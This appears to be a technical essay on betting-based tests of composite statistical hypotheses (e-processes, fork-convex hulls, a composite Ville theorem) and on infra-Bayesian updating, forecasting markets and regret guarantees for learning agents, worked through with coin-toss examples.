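Skeptic can't refute this hypothesis with a test supermartingale. Write M(h) for her capital after the history h, and M(hH) and M(hT) for her capital if the next toss is heads or tails. Neither coin may expect her capital to grow, so after every history

0.1 M(hH) + 0.9 M(hT) ≤ M(h) and 0.9 M(hH) + 0.1 M(hT) ≤ M(h).

Under the alternating coin, her expected capital after the next toss is the left side of the first inequality on odd tosses and the left side of the second on even tosses, so it never exceeds her current capital. By Ville's inequality, she has at most a 5 percent chance of ever multiplying her money by 20, just as if the hypothesis were true.

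One of the allowed coins lands heads 90 percent of the time and the other lands tails 90 percent of the time, so a ticket on either side costs 0.9. A Skeptic who knows about the alternation wants tails tickets on odd tosses, but she pays 0.9 for a 0.9 chance of receiving 1, so her expected profit is zero.

Bets that extend over many tosses don't help her. T'Joens and colleagues explain that the game-theoretic price of any payoff, even one that depends on the entire sequence, follows from the forecasts for single rounds. At the prices above, a ticket that pays 1 if half the tosses come up heads in the long run costs the full 1, although every member of the hypothesis gives that event probability zero.

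### Switching between members

*Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) describes the general pattern using *fork-convexity*. A fork-convex combination of two distributions over sequences follows the first up to some round s, then either stays with it, with weight h, or switches to the second, with weight 1 − h. The weight h may depend on the outcomes so far. After a switch, the second distribution continues as it would have done after the same history. If s = 0, this is an ordinary mixture. A set is fork-convex if it contains all such combinations of its members, and the *fork-convex hull* of a set is the smallest fork-convex set that contains it. Adding limits gives the closed fork-convex hull.

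Ramdas and colleagues prove that a test supermartingale for a set is also a test supermartingale for the set's closed fork-convex hull. The argument for the alternating coin is an example, since that coin switches between the two biases on every toss. The closed hull of the two-coin hypothesis contains exactly the environments whose chance of heads stays in [0.1, 0.9] after every history (an original calculation). These include the fair coin, which is different from the equal mixture of the two coins. The fair coin almost surely produces half heads in the long run, an outcome that has probability zero under the mixture.

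Taking the hull adds nothing to a round-by-round hypothesis, which already allows every switch, but it can greatly enlarge other hypotheses. A sequence is *exchangeable* if reordering any finite number of its outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged. By de Finetti's theorem, the exchangeable distributions over heads and tails are exactly the mixtures of coins with a fixed chance of heads. The hypothesis "the sequence is exchangeable" therefore extends the two-coin hypothesis to all biases.

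For this hypothesis, Ramdas and colleagues show that the closed fork-convex hull contains every distribution over sequences of heads and tails, including, for each sequence, the one that gives it probability 1. Under that distribution, a test supermartingale's next value is certain, so it can't rise along the sequence. Since this holds for every sequence, Skeptic's capital never exceeds its starting value, however she bets. The same conclusion follows from the prices. The hypothesis allows a coin that almost always lands heads and another that almost always lands tails, so a ticket on either side costs 1.

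### Separate games

We can fix this by letting Skeptic play a separate game against each coin, starting with a capital of 1 in each, and counting only the smaller of her two capitals. In the game against the 0.1 coin she bets at that coin's fair prices, so a ticket on heads costs only 0.1.

Suppose she suspects the alternation. Against the 0.1 coin she has no reason to bet on odd tosses, where the chances agree. On even tosses she multiplies her capital by 0.9/0.1 = 9 if heads comes up and by 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 if tails does. Against the 0.9 coin she sits out the even tosses and makes the corresponding bet on tails at odd ones. If she is right about the alternation, each pair of tosses adds on average

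0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9 = 0.8 ln 9 ≈ 1.76 nats

to the logarithm of her capital in *both* games. The first four tosses are tails, heads, tails, heads with probability 0.66, and then she has 81 in each. After ten pairs with one unexpected outcome in each game, she has 9⁸, or about 43 million, in each.

The smaller capital is valid evidence against the whole hypothesis. If the 0.1 coin is the real one, her game against that coin is fair, so by Ville's inequality her capital in that game has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. The smaller capital is never more than this, so its chance of reaching 20 is also at most 5 percent. The same holds for the 0.9 coin. Under a mixture, the chance is a weighted average of the chances under the two coins, so it is at most 5 percent too.

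A process like this is an *e-process*, meaning that it is nonnegative and, for each allowed distribution, never exceeds some capital process that is fair under that distribution. Equivalently, its expected value when Skeptic stops is at most 1 under every allowed distribution, whatever stopping rule she uses.

The smaller capital is not a test supermartingale, however. If the first toss is tails, Skeptic has 1 against the 0.1 coin and 9 against the 0.9 coin, so the smaller capital is still 1. Under the 0.9 coin, its expected value after the next toss is then 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1/9 ≈ 8.1. But the 0.9 coin lands tails on the first toss only one time in ten, and if it lands heads, the smaller capital falls to 1/9. Before the first toss, the expected value after two tosses is therefore about 0.91. A test supermartingale must never be expected to grow, whatever the history, but an e-process may be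 expected to grow after some histories if they were unlikely enough beforehand.

The table gives the average growth, in nats per toss, that a Skeptic who knows the real rule can achieve. The figures are original calculations.

| Real chance of heads | In the two-coin hypothesis? | In its closed fork-convex hull? | One capital | Smaller of two capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |
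| 0.5 | No | Yes | 0 | 0.51 |
| Alternating 0.1 and 0.9 | No | Yes | 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.95 | No | No | 0.017 | 0.017 |

One can object that nobody holds the smaller capital. It comes from an accounting rule, and Skeptic bets at better prices than any the hypothesis as a whole offers. Ramdas and colleagues answer with a modified game, in which the forecaster agrees to play against Skeptic once for every member of the hypothesis, on condition that only Skeptic's worst result counts. This seems a fair demand to make of someone who claims that one of the two coins is the real one, but it departs from the original game, in which Skeptic needed only the stated prices.

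Exchangeability involves infinitely many games, one for each bias, but the smallest capital is easy to find because it always comes from the game against the bias that fits the data best. If the outcomes alternate and Skeptic bets on this, her smallest capital after any even number t of tosses is 2^t. Ramdas and colleagues also construct an e-process for a Skeptic who suspects only that each outcome depends on the one before it. They apply it to rainfall in North London on 4,404 days from 2007 to 2019, of which 59 percent had rain. The e-process gives overwhelming evidence against exchangeability, although no test supermartingale could have given any.

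As with other bets, the result depends on what Skeptic looks for. This e-process goes to zero on the perfectly regular sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, … because each outcome is followed equally often by a repeat and by a change. It also can't be powerful against every departure from exchangeability. For example, if only the first toss has a different bias from the rest, later tosses add no evidence. The evidence is also limited for other deviations with a finite sum.

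### Why averaging over the biases fails

If we put a prior on the two coins, average them into one distribution, and bet against that distribution, our capital is an ordinary martingale. Large capital is then evidence against the average, but not necessarily against each coin.

Suppose the prior gives each coin probability 1/2, and Skeptic stakes everything on tails at every toss, at the average's prices. Her first ticket costs 0.5, and after 22 tails in a row she has multiplied her capital by 20.3. If the real coin is the 0.1 coin, this run has probability 0.9²², or 9.8 percent, about twice what Ville's inequality allows for a valid test. Under the 0.9 coin the probability is practically zero, so the average over the prior is 4.9 percent. The prior has split the permitted error unevenly between the coins, and the hypothesis gives no grounds for relying on that prior.

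Dividing the capital by 2 would correct the problem with two coins, but with a continuous range of biases the error can grow without limit. Suppose the hypothesis is that the coin has some fixed bias, and the prior is uniform over all biases from 0 to 1. A Skeptic who always stakes everything on heads has n + 1 times her initial capital after n heads. If the coin always lands heads, which the hypothesis allows, she is certain to "refute" a true hypothesis by reaching 20 times her initial capital after 19 tosses, and her capital keeps growing as the heads continue.

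Skeptic may still average over the *alternatives* she suspects, because this only divides her money among several strategies. The e-process for the London rainfall uses a prior to average over the ways one day's weather may depend on the last, but it compares the result with the best-fitting fixed bias rather than an average over biases.

### The composite version of Ville's theorem

Ville proved that, for a single distribution, an event has probability zero exactly when some test martingale goes to infinity on every sequence in the event. *A composite generalization of Ville's martingale theorem using e-processes* (Ruf, Larsson and colleagues, 2022) extends this theorem to sets of distributions. The extension replaces the martingale with an e-process and needs a stricter kind of null event.

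The obvious candidate is an event to which every allowed distribution gives probability zero. Such an event is called *polar*. Ruf and colleagues show that this is too weak. Their replacement uses alarm rules. An alarm rule decides after each round, from the outcomes so far, whether to sound an alarm. To cover an event A, it must sound at some finite time on every sequence in A. The *inverse capital measure* of A is

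ν(A) = inf over alarm rules that cover A of ( sup over allowed P of P(the alarm ever sounds) ).

It is the lowest worst-case probability of a false alarm that such rules can achieve or approach. The theorem holds for any set of distributions and any event A:

**ν(A) = 0 if and only if some e-process for the set goes to infinity on every sequence in A.**

To prove this, first suppose ν(A) = 0. Then for each n there is an alarm rule that covers A and has a false-alarm probability of at most 1/2^n under every allowed distribution. Let the e-process be the number of these alarms that have sounded so far. Its expected value never exceeds 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and on every sequence in A all the alarms eventually sound, so it goes to infinity. Conversely, suppose an e-process goes to infinity on A. The rule that sounds an alarm when the e-process reaches c covers A, and its false-alarm probability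 is at most 1/c under every allowed distribution. Since c can be arbitrarily large, ν(A) = 0.

A version also holds for events that are merely improbable. For any level below 1/ν(A), some e-process reaches that level on every sequence in A, but none reaches a level above 1/ν(A) on all of them.

In the two-coin example, let A be the event that half the tosses come up heads in the long run. One alarm rule sounds if the share of heads is between 30 and 70 percent at toss 20 or any later toss. By an original calculation, its false-alarm probability is below 5 percent under either coin, and starting at toss 45 instead reduces it to below 0.1 percent. Starting later still brings it as close to zero as one likes. So ν(A) = 0, and some e-process goes to infinity on every sequence in A.

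A simplified version of one of Ruf and colleagues' examples shows how a polar event can fail to be null in the stricter sense. Suppose a coin lands heads exactly once, after n tails, and the hypothesis has one member for every whole number n. Every member gives probability zero to the all-tails sequence. But an alarm rule that covers this sequence has to sound after some finite number of tails, say m, and it then gives a false alarm with certainty if n is m or more. So ν equals 1. As the tails continue, Skeptic refutes one member after another, becoming infinitely rich against each, but she never refutes the hypothesis as a whole, because infinitely many members have still predicted every toss correctly and her smallest capital never exceeds 1.

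The gap arises because the alarm must be raised in finite time. Ruf and colleagues note that if someone could see the whole infinite sequence at once, the inverse capital measure of an event would be the largest probability that any member assigns to it.

### Closed convex sets

The all-tails example works only because the hypothesis is not a closed set. As n grows, its members approach the distribution that produces only tails, which a closed set would have to include. If that distribution were included, the all-tails environment would satisfy the hypothesis, and there would be nothing to refute.

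Convexity makes no difference to what a test can achieve. Suppose a single-stage test has a payoff that depends on a finite number of outcomes. If no member of a set gives the payoff an expected value above 1, then no average of members does, and neither does any limit of such averages. The test is therefore valid for a set exactly when it is valid for the set's closed convex hull. The same is true of e-processes and ordinary averages. Ramdas and colleagues point out that any e-process for coins with a fixed bias is also valid for all exchangeable distributions, because an observer who sees only one sequence can't tell whether the coin was chosen at random. This matches infra-Bayesianism, which loses nothing by requiring its sets to be closed and convex.

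Averaging the two coins over whole sequences adds only the lottery before the first toss, while averaging them separately on every toss adds fair coins, alternating coins and everything else in the fork-convex hull.

The following result is an original derivation. Suppose a set of distributions over infinite sequences is closed and convex, with finitely many outcomes per round. Some e-process goes to infinity with probability one under an environment, and so refutes the set, exactly when the environment is singular with respect to *every* member of the set, meaning that for each member, some event has probability zero under that member but one under the environment.

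One direction is immediate, since the event that the e-process goes to infinity has probability one under the environment and zero under each member. The other direction uses a zero-sum game in which Skeptic picks a test that uses finitely many outcomes and an opponent picks a member of the set. Skeptic's score is the probability that her test rejects under the environment, minus the probability that it rejects under the chosen member. If the opponent moves first, singularity lets her score as close to 1 as she likes. Because the set is closed and convex, she can do just as well moving first, by the minimax theorem. She therefore has tests that almost always reject under the environment and almost never reject under any member. Adding up a series of increasingly reliable tests, as in Ruf and colleagues' proof, gives the e-process.

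The alternating coin is singular with respect to every mixture of the two coins, so an e-process can refute the two-coin hypothesis, as the separate games did. An environment can also lie outside a hypothesis's set without being singular with respect to all of the set's members. The hypothesis is then false because its set does not contain the environment, but no e-process refutes it with probability one.

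So the betting criterion closest to membership depends on the hypothesis. For a round-by-round hypothesis, Skeptic needs only one capital, and the criteria differ over deviations too small to add up. If a hypothesis links rounds, one capital tests only for membership in its closed fork-convex hull, and she needs an e-process to test the hypothesis itself. Ramdas and colleagues prove that a test supermartingale can match or exceed a given e-process only if that e-process is valid for the whole closed hull.

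### Why bandit models avoid the gap

Appel and Kosoy's models are already round-by-round hypotheses, because nature may choose a different distribution from the action's credal set in every round and may react to what the learner did before. Switching between consistent environments therefore always gives another consistent environment, so taking the hull adds no new ones.

The drawback is that no single model of this kind can express the two-coin hypothesis when each toss is a round. The learner's class can contain two exact models, one for each coin, but the alternating coin satisfies neither. The class can instead contain the model [0.1, 0.9], which the alternating coin does satisfy. Suppose the learner guesses each toss and earns 1 for every correct guess. The maximin value is 0.9 per round under either exact model but only 0.1 under the interval, since the worst coin in the interval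 favors the side the learner did not name. The interval's value is so much lower because it discards the information that the bias stays the same.

A model may link events *within* a round, so when a whole episode counts as one round, it can constrain everything in the episode jointly. Suppose that, under the model, each episode consists of two tosses of the same coin, which may be either of the two and may change between episodes. Then "tails, heads" has probability 0.09 whichever coin is used, while the alternating coin produces it 81 percent of the time. Skeptic can now bet on it with a single capital, multiplying her money by 9 if it happens and by about 0.21 if it doesn't. She gains 1.48 nats per episode on average, not much less than the 1.76 she gained per pair with separate games.

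Crisp causal laws, the infra-Bayesian hypotheses about entire infinite histories, can link all the rounds. One example is the law that the same one of two coins is tossed in every round. For such hypotheses, a Skeptic with a single capital may be unable to refute the hypothesis even when the environment is clearly outside the set, and updating the hypothesis after some of the tosses requires more than a credal set.

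## Infradistributions with scaled measures and added constants

Suppose an agent holds the two-coin hypothesis, that its coin has either a 0.1 or a 0.9 chance of heads on every toss. If the first toss lands tails, the agent gets nothing. If it lands heads, the agent chooses between a sure 0.5 and a ticket that pays 1 if the next toss lands tails. The figures for this example are original calculations.

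Before the first toss, the agent compares the two plans by their worst cases. The ticket pays only after a head followed by a tail, which has probability 0.09 under either coin, so it is worth 0.09. The sure payment requires only a head, but its worst case is the 0.1 coin, under which it is worth 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The agent therefore plans to take the ticket.

Then the first toss lands heads. The obvious update conditions each of the hypothesis's distributions on this outcome separately, which leaves both coins in the set. The ticket is now worth only 0.1, because the coin might be the 0.9 coin, so the agent takes the sure 0.5 instead. If it always does this, its guarantee at the start is 0.05 instead of 0.09. Decision theorists call such a reversal *dynamic inconsistency*.

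The reversal happens because updating each coin separately discards the probability it gave to the observed head. As adamShimi points out, an ordinary Bayesian update favors the environments that predicted the observation better, but updating each environment separately keeps them all in the set and treats them equally.

Round-by-round hypotheses don't have this problem. If the chance of heads can be anything in [0.4, 0.6] on every toss, the worst chance for the second toss doesn't depend on the chance on the first. An agent that updates each member separately and makes the best worst-case choice after every history therefore also follows a plan that is best as judged from the start. Because the two-coin hypothesis links the tosses, the worst case for one branch can conflict with the worst case for the whole plan.

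### Scale factors and constants

Infra-Bayesianism keeps the agent to its plan by storing two numbers with each distribution. An *a-measure* is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ ≥ 0 is a scale factor and b ≥ 0 is a constant. The a-measure assigns a payoff f the value λE_μ[f] + b. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* (2020), a post in Appel and Kosoy's original sequence, attaches the same numbers to environments. For an environment, λ is roughly how much the agent cares about it, or the probability that the agent is in it, and b is the expected payoff from the cases where the agent is not in it.

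An infradistribution H is a closed convex set of such pairs. It values a payoff f between 0 and 1 at its worst case,

E_H(f) = inf over (λμ, b) in H of ( λE_μ[f] + b ),

and it is normalized so that E_H(0) = 0 and E_H(1) = 1. A credal set is the crisp case, in which the pairs that determine the worst case all have λ = 1 and b = 0. Since different sets of pairs can give every payoff the same value, the full definition uses the largest such set. This set also contains some measures with negative parts, offset by a large enough constant, but they never determine the worst case. A continuity condition completes the definition.

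To update on an observation, the agent must specify g, the payoff it would have received if the observation had not occurred. For each pair, the update keeps the part of λμ that agrees with the observation and adds the expected value of g over the rest to b. It then normalizes the whole set. If L is the observed event, the updated value of f is

[ E_H(f on L, g elsewhere) − E_H(0 on L, g elsewhere) ] / [ E_H(1 on L, g elsewhere) − E_H(0 on L, g elsewhere) ].

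Only the first term depends on f, so the updated values rank the agent's remaining options in the same order as the original values ranked the complete plans, as dynamic consistency requires. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* normalizes the beliefs for all policies together because a separate shift and scale for each policy could change their order.

In the example, g = 0. After a head, the 0.1 coin has a scale factor of 0.1 and the 0.9 coin has one of 0.9. Without normalization, a sure payment of 1 is worth the smaller of these, 0.1, so the update divides everything by 0.1. The updated value of a payoff f is then

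min( E₀.₁[f], 9 E₀.₉[f] ),

where the subscripts give the coin's chance of heads. The ticket on tails is worth min(0.9, 9 × 0.1) = 0.9 and the sure payment is worth 0.5, so the agent keeps to its plan.

The table shows what happens if the agent would have received something after a first toss of tails.

| Payoff if the first toss is tails | Ticket, from the start | Sure 0.5, from the start | Ticket, after the update | Sure 0.5, after the update |
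|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Updating each coin separately gives 0.10 and 0.50 in every row, so this matches the original plan in the last two rows but not in the first. When tails would have paid well, the 0.9 coin is the worst case for the whole plan, and the agent protects itself against that coin by taking the sure payment.

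The agent therefore has to know what it would have received in a history that didn't happen. adamShimi notes that the theory doesn't solve the problem of computing this payoff.

### When an updated belief is true

In the discussion below *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, one of its authors describes hypotheses as properties that reality may have. The learning guarantee then applies to every property in the hypothesis class that holds for the true environment. For a credal set, having the property means that the environment belongs to the set.

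A natural extension to all infradistributions, formulated here as an original definition, is that H is true of an environment with distribution P when

E_H(f) ≤ E_P[f] for every payoff f between 0 and 1.

The belief's lower bound on an expected payoff is then never higher than the payoff's actual expectation in the environment. For a credal set, this means that the environment's distribution P belongs to the set, because any distribution outside a closed convex set gives some payoff a lower expectation than every member does. For a general infradistribution, it means that H contains the pair (P, 0), which has a scale factor of 1 and no added constant.

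The infra-Bayesian update does not preserve this kind of truth. Suppose the real coin is the 0.9 coin, so the two-coin hypothesis is true. If the first toss lands heads, and tails would have paid nothing, the agent then values the ticket on tails at 0.9, but the ticket's real expectation is 0.1. For payoffs that depend only on the next toss, nine times the expectation under the 0.9 coin is never less than the expectation under the 0.1 coin. The agent therefore values all such payoffs as if it were certain it had the 0.1 coin, even after seeing a head.

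If tails would have paid 0.5, the update produces a belief that is true of no environment. The belief values a sure payment of 0.5 at 0.9, but the expectation of that payment is 0.5 under every distribution. The 0.9 is a position between the agent's lowest and highest guarantees, not an amount of reward. Calculated before the coin is tossed, the guarantee is 0.05 if the agent receives nothing after heads and 0.55 if it receives 1. Receiving 0.5 raises the guarantee to 0.50, which is 90 percent of the way from 0.05 to 0.55.

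To judge whether an updated belief is true, we must therefore compare the original hypothesis with the environment over complete histories. The original guarantee of 0.09 for a plan to buy the ticket after a head still holds, because the plan earns exactly that on average under the 0.9 coin. The updated set also contains the 0.9 coin's distribution, with a scale factor of 9. But to recognize it as the true one, an observer would need to know how probable the first head was in the environment.

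With separate updating, by contrast, a true description stays true after any observation to which the environment's distribution gives a positive probability. If that distribution is in the credal set, then its conditional distribution is in the updated set. Separate updating therefore suits someone who wants to know what the coin may do now, but it can lead someone who has made a plan to abandon it. In the same discussion, a reader assumed that the theory updates every distribution separately. The reply was that it does not, and that updating a crisp belief generally gives one that is not crisp.

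### Dynamic consistency can preserve a bad plan

Suppose the agent is paid only if the first ten tosses all land heads, and must then choose between a ticket on heads and a ticket on tails. The infra-Bayesian agent with the two-coin hypothesis bets on tails, though after ten heads nearly everyone would bet on heads. Judged from the start, the worst case for either plan is the 0.1 coin, under which ten heads are extremely unlikely. Under that coin, the ticket on tails is worth 9 × 10⁻¹¹ and the ticket on heads 1 × 10⁻¹¹. The agent therefore gains 8 × 10⁻¹¹ under one coin and gives up about 0.28 under the other. The update leads to the same choice as the original plan, so the fault lies in applying the worst case to a hypothesis that contains both coins.

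A better choice is to treat the two coins as separate hypotheses and put a prior over them. Infra-Bayesianism's version of Bayes' rule updates each hypothesis individually and multiplies its weight by the probability that the hypothesis gives to the observation. With equal prior weights, ten heads favor the 0.9 coin by about 3.5 billion to one, and the agent bets on heads. The agent can learn which of its hypotheses to rely on, but it still evaluates uncertainty within a hypothesis by the worst case.

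*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* tests the benefits and drawbacks of this protection in an experiment where an agent chooses repeatedly between two arms, one of which gives a reward more often. In a risky world, that arm also occasionally gives a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had a prior over which arm was better but assigned no probabilities to safe and risky worlds. When 99 percent of worlds were risky, its median regret, here measured against the best policy for someone who knows the actual world, was 9.6. A Bayesian agent that assumed only 1 percent were risky had a median regret of about 610. But when 99 percent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

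For partial hypotheses, the "probability" in this version of Bayes' rule depends on g, the payoff assigned to histories other than the observed one. It is the denominator of the update formula and measures how much the agent's choices after the observation can affect its guarantee. For a credal set, it equals the observation's lower probability when g = 0 and its upper probability when g = 1 (original calculation).

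A true hypothesis can therefore lose all its weight. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to the true repeated-bits hypothesis and the hypothesis that all the bits are independent fair tosses. The first bit is 1, and the agent would have received nothing if it had been 0. The repeated-bits hypothesis leaves the first bit free, so its lower probability of a 1 is zero, and its weight falls to zero. The agent can now choose between a sure 0.6 and a ticket that pays 1 if the second bit repeats the first. It values the ticket at 0.5 and takes the sure payment, although the ticket is certain to pay. If the agent would instead have received 1 for a first bit of 0, the weight of the repeated-bits hypothesis rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the agent values the ticket at 0.83 and takes it.

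No Skeptic has made any money against the repeated-bits hypothesis in either case. The hypothesis's weight fell to zero because, in its worst case, the first bit is 0 and the agent gets nothing no matter what it planned to do after a 1. These weights guide decisions but, unlike Skeptic's capital, don't measure evidence against a hypothesis.

### Why Skeptic's usual game needs a crisp belief

Skeptic's game relies on two properties of the prices that come from a credal set. First, multiplying a payoff by a positive number multiplies its lower expectation by the same number, so Skeptic can increase her bets in proportion to her capital. Second, adding a sure amount to a payoff raises its lower expectation by that amount, so she can subtract the price of a ticket from its payoff without changing the lower expectation of the rest.

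A general infradistribution need not have either property. By Appel and Kosoy's duality theorem, every rule for valuing payoffs between 0 and 1 corresponds to exactly one infradistribution if it is uniformly continuous and concave, never values a larger payoff below a smaller one, and values 0 at 0 and 1 at 1. (Concave means that an average of two payoffs is worth at least the average of their values.) The crisp beliefs are those whose values also scale with the stake and shift with added constants.

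The belief updated with a payoff of 0.5 for tails assigns a value of 1 to a sure payment of 1, but 0.9 to a sure payment of 0.5. If Skeptic could sell payoffs at these values, as she can sell them at their lower expectations under a credal set, she could sell a promise of 0.5 for 0.9. She would gain 0.4 whatever the coin did, so her winnings would not be evidence about the coin.

When nothing is paid for tails, Skeptic cannot make a riskless profit of this kind on the next toss, but she can sell tickets on tails for 0.9. If the real coin is the 0.9 coin, she expects to gain 0.8 per ticket. Her profit counts against the claim that the coin is the 0.1 coin, but nobody made that claim. It does not count against the agent's original hypothesis, which is true.

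Skeptic could instead bet against the set of environments that the updated belief is true of. When that set isn't empty, it is a credal set, so the game is well defined. But this game would also test the wrong claim. After one head, the set contains only the 0.1 coin if tails would have paid nothing, and it is empty if tails would have paid 0.5.

A workable game has to start before the update. Any infradistribution whose relevant scale factors and constants are bounded is the update of some credal set, by the following original derivation. Let K be a number at least as large as λ + b for every relevant pair (λμ, b). The derivation adds two outcomes for histories that didn't happen, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. Each pair then becomes an ordinary probability distribution, which spreads probability λ/K over the original outcomes in proportion to μ, gives b/K to the extra outcome worth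 1, and gives the remainder to the one worth 0. Updating on the event that neither extra outcome occurred gives back the original infradistribution.

The infradistribution doesn't determine K, but Skeptic's winnings depend on it. Suppose the first toss had a chance of heads of 1/9 under one coin and 1 under the other, with later tosses as before. If tails paid nothing, a first head would leave the same updated belief as it does when the chances are 0.1 and 0.9, because normalization preserves only the ratio of the two chances. But a Skeptic who staked everything on a first head at each coin's fair price would multiply her capital by 9 under the first coin and by 1 under the second. With chances of 0.1 and 0.9, she would multiply it by 10 and about 1.11.

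A game for non-crisp beliefs would therefore need three things that the belief does not contain: the outcomes that could have happened but did not, the probability each distribution gave to the actual outcome, and bets that Skeptic made before she saw that outcome. With these, she is playing the ordinary game against the original credal set. If that set links the rounds, as the two-coin hypothesis does, she needs an e-process.

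## What the proof of a regret guarantee uses

The regret theorems for infra-Bayesian learners assume that a hypothesis is true in the membership sense, but their proofs use a betting argument. The learner sets prices for its future observations, and imaginary bettors trade at those prices. Its forecasts are good because no bettor can become too rich. The proofs use the membership assumption in only one step, where a statement about Skeptic's capital can replace it.

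### Forecasts that a known bettor can't beat

The method goes back to *Defensive forecasting*, a 2005 paper by Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Shafer. In its basic game, Forecaster announces a probability p for an event, and Skeptic then buys or sells tickets on the event at price p. If Forecaster knows how many tickets Skeptic would buy at every price, he can choose the price accordingly.

Suppose this number changes continuously with the price. *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution* shows that Forecaster can then always stop Skeptic's capital from growing. If she would neither buy nor sell at some price, he announces that price. If she would buy at every price, he announces 1, the most a ticket can pay. If she would sell at every price, he announces 0, so she gets nothing for her tickets. Without continuity, Forecaster may have no safe price. For example, if Skeptic buys one ticket at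 any price below 0.5 and sells one at any other price, Reality can let her win at least half a unit in every round.

*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) proves the same result for forecasts over a general set of outcomes. *Predictions as statements and decisions* relates the result to Levin's lemma that, for any test of randomness, there are forecasts that are ideal by that test.

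Forecaster has to know Skeptic's strategy at least one round ahead. Real critics usually won't disclose theirs, but a learner can invent its own critics and make forecasts that none of these invented critics can beat.

### A market for partial hypotheses

Kosoy applies this idea to partial hypotheses in her 2017 paper. She also draws on logical induction, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues' method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. The probabilities are prices in a market where many traders bet on the statements. Kosoy's gamblers bet on future observations instead.

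After every history, the forecaster announces a probability distribution over the whole infinite future. A gambler can buy any payoff that depends continuously on the future and the forecast, at a price equal to its expected value under the forecast. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that, for every such bet, some forecast puts all its probability on the futures where the bet pays most, given that forecast. If the forecaster announces it, the price equals the largest possible payoff, so the gambler can't profit.

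Kosoy handles a countable list of gamblers by giving them limited budgets and combining their bets into one weighted sum. The forecaster prevents this sum from making a profit. Each gambler can therefore gain only a limited amount, because the others can lose only a limited amount.

An original example with the repeated bits shows how such a market learns. Let q be the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the second bit of a pair repeats the first. One gambler expects a repeat and buys 1 − q tickets. Another thinks the second bit is a fair toss and buys 3(0.5 − q) tickets, so it sells when q is above 0.5. Their orders cancel at q = 0.625, where the first gambler buys 0.375 tickets from the second. If the bit repeats, the seller loses about 0.14 to the buyer. A seller with a budget of 3 can afford 21 such losses before it has to withdraw and the price rises toward 1.

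For every partial hypothesis on her list and every tolerance ε, Kosoy includes a gambler that bets only when the forecast is more than ε away from the hypothesis. The hypothesis is a convex set and the forecast lies outside it, so some payoff has a higher expected value under every member of the set than under the forecast. If the hypothesis is true, buying this payoff has a positive expected profit whichever member generates the observations. This holds even if the environment reacts to the forecasts.

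A gambler with a positive expected profit could still sink ever deeper into debt through bad luck if its edge is thin and its stakes are large. Kosoy therefore makes the bets *prudent*, meaning the expected profit is at least a fixed fraction of the amount at risk. Her gamblers also wait until their earlier bets are nearly settled before making new ones. Then, with probability one, a gambler's debts stay bounded, and it becomes infinitely rich if its stakes add up to infinity. The forecaster rules out infinite wealth, so the stakes have a finite sum and the forecast ends up within ε of the hypothesis. Since there are gamblers for arbitrarily small ε, the forecast converges to every true hypothesis on the list.

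If the repeated-bits rule is on the list and the bits obey it, then for every fixed k, the forecaster's probability of a repeat k pairs ahead goes to 1. The rule doesn't constrain the forecasts of the free bits. The theorem gives no rate of convergence and doesn't imply that the forecaster ever becomes confident that the rule will hold forever.

These gamblers bet *for* a hypothesis at the forecaster's prices, whereas Skeptic bets *against* the hypothesis at the hypothesis's own prices. Appel and Kosoy's regret proof connects the two kinds of bet.

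### From forecasts to actions

A learner that acts has to decide what to try as well as what to expect. Appel and Kosoy adapt an algorithm called Estimations to Decisions, or E2D, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 for hypotheses with exact probabilities. In each round:

1. An estimator issues a forecast M̂, which gives a distribution over observations for every action.
2. The agent chooses a probability distribution p over its actions.
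3. It draws an action from p, receives an observation and a reward, and passes them to the estimator.
4. It drops every hypothesis whose total distance from the forecasts so far exceeds a limit β.

For one action, the distance is the squared Hellinger distance from the forecast to the hypothesis's credal set. For a whole round, the algorithm averages this distance over the actions, weighted by p, to get D.

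The choice of p in step 2 has to balance two aims. The agent wants a high reward according to the forecast, but a hypothesis with a higher maximin value may be right and the forecast wrong. It can ignore such a hypothesis only if p is likely to reveal the disagreement. The *decision-estimation coefficient* measures how well the best p can do:

dec_ε(H, M̂) = min over p of max over w of Σ w(M) · ( max f^M − E_p[f^M̂(a)] ), subject to Σ w(M) · D(M) ≤ ε².

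H is the class of hypotheses, max f^M is M's maximin value, and f^M̂(a) is the forecast reward for action a. The weights w(M) are nonnegative and sum to at most 1. The coefficient is the largest amount by which a hypothesis's maximin value can exceed the forecast reward while the hypothesis remains close to the forecast on the actions the agent is likely to take. A hypothesis at twice the permitted distance still counts, but with half the weight. dec_ε(H), written without M̂, is the coefficient for the worst possible forecast.

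The original coefficient for exact hypotheses compares M's best reward with the reward M predicts for the chosen actions. A partial hypothesis gives only a lower bound on that reward, so Appel and Kosoy use the forecast reward instead.

In an original example, the agent again chooses between a ticket that pays 1 on heads and a sure 0.3, but this time it sees the toss only if it takes the ticket. One hypothesis puts the chance of heads in [0.4, 0.6] and has a maximin value of 0.4. The other puts it in [0.1, 0.2] and has a maximin value of 0.3. The forecast gives heads a chance of 0.2, so the sure payment looks better, but if the agent always took it, it would never learn whether the more valuable hypothesis was right. With a million rounds ahead, a permitted failure probability of δ = 0.01 and the best p, the agent takes the ticket in about 1.6 percent of rounds. If the forecast stays at 0.2,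 the agent drops the hypothesis [0.4, 0.6] after about 15,700 rounds. By then it has taken the ticket about 250 times and lost about 25 in expected payoff.

### Why two error bounds are enough

Appel and Kosoy split the regret in each round into two parts. The first is the gap between the maximin value of a true hypothesis and the forecast reward, and the second is the gap between the forecast reward and the reward the environment gives. They need a separate bound on the estimator's errors for each part.

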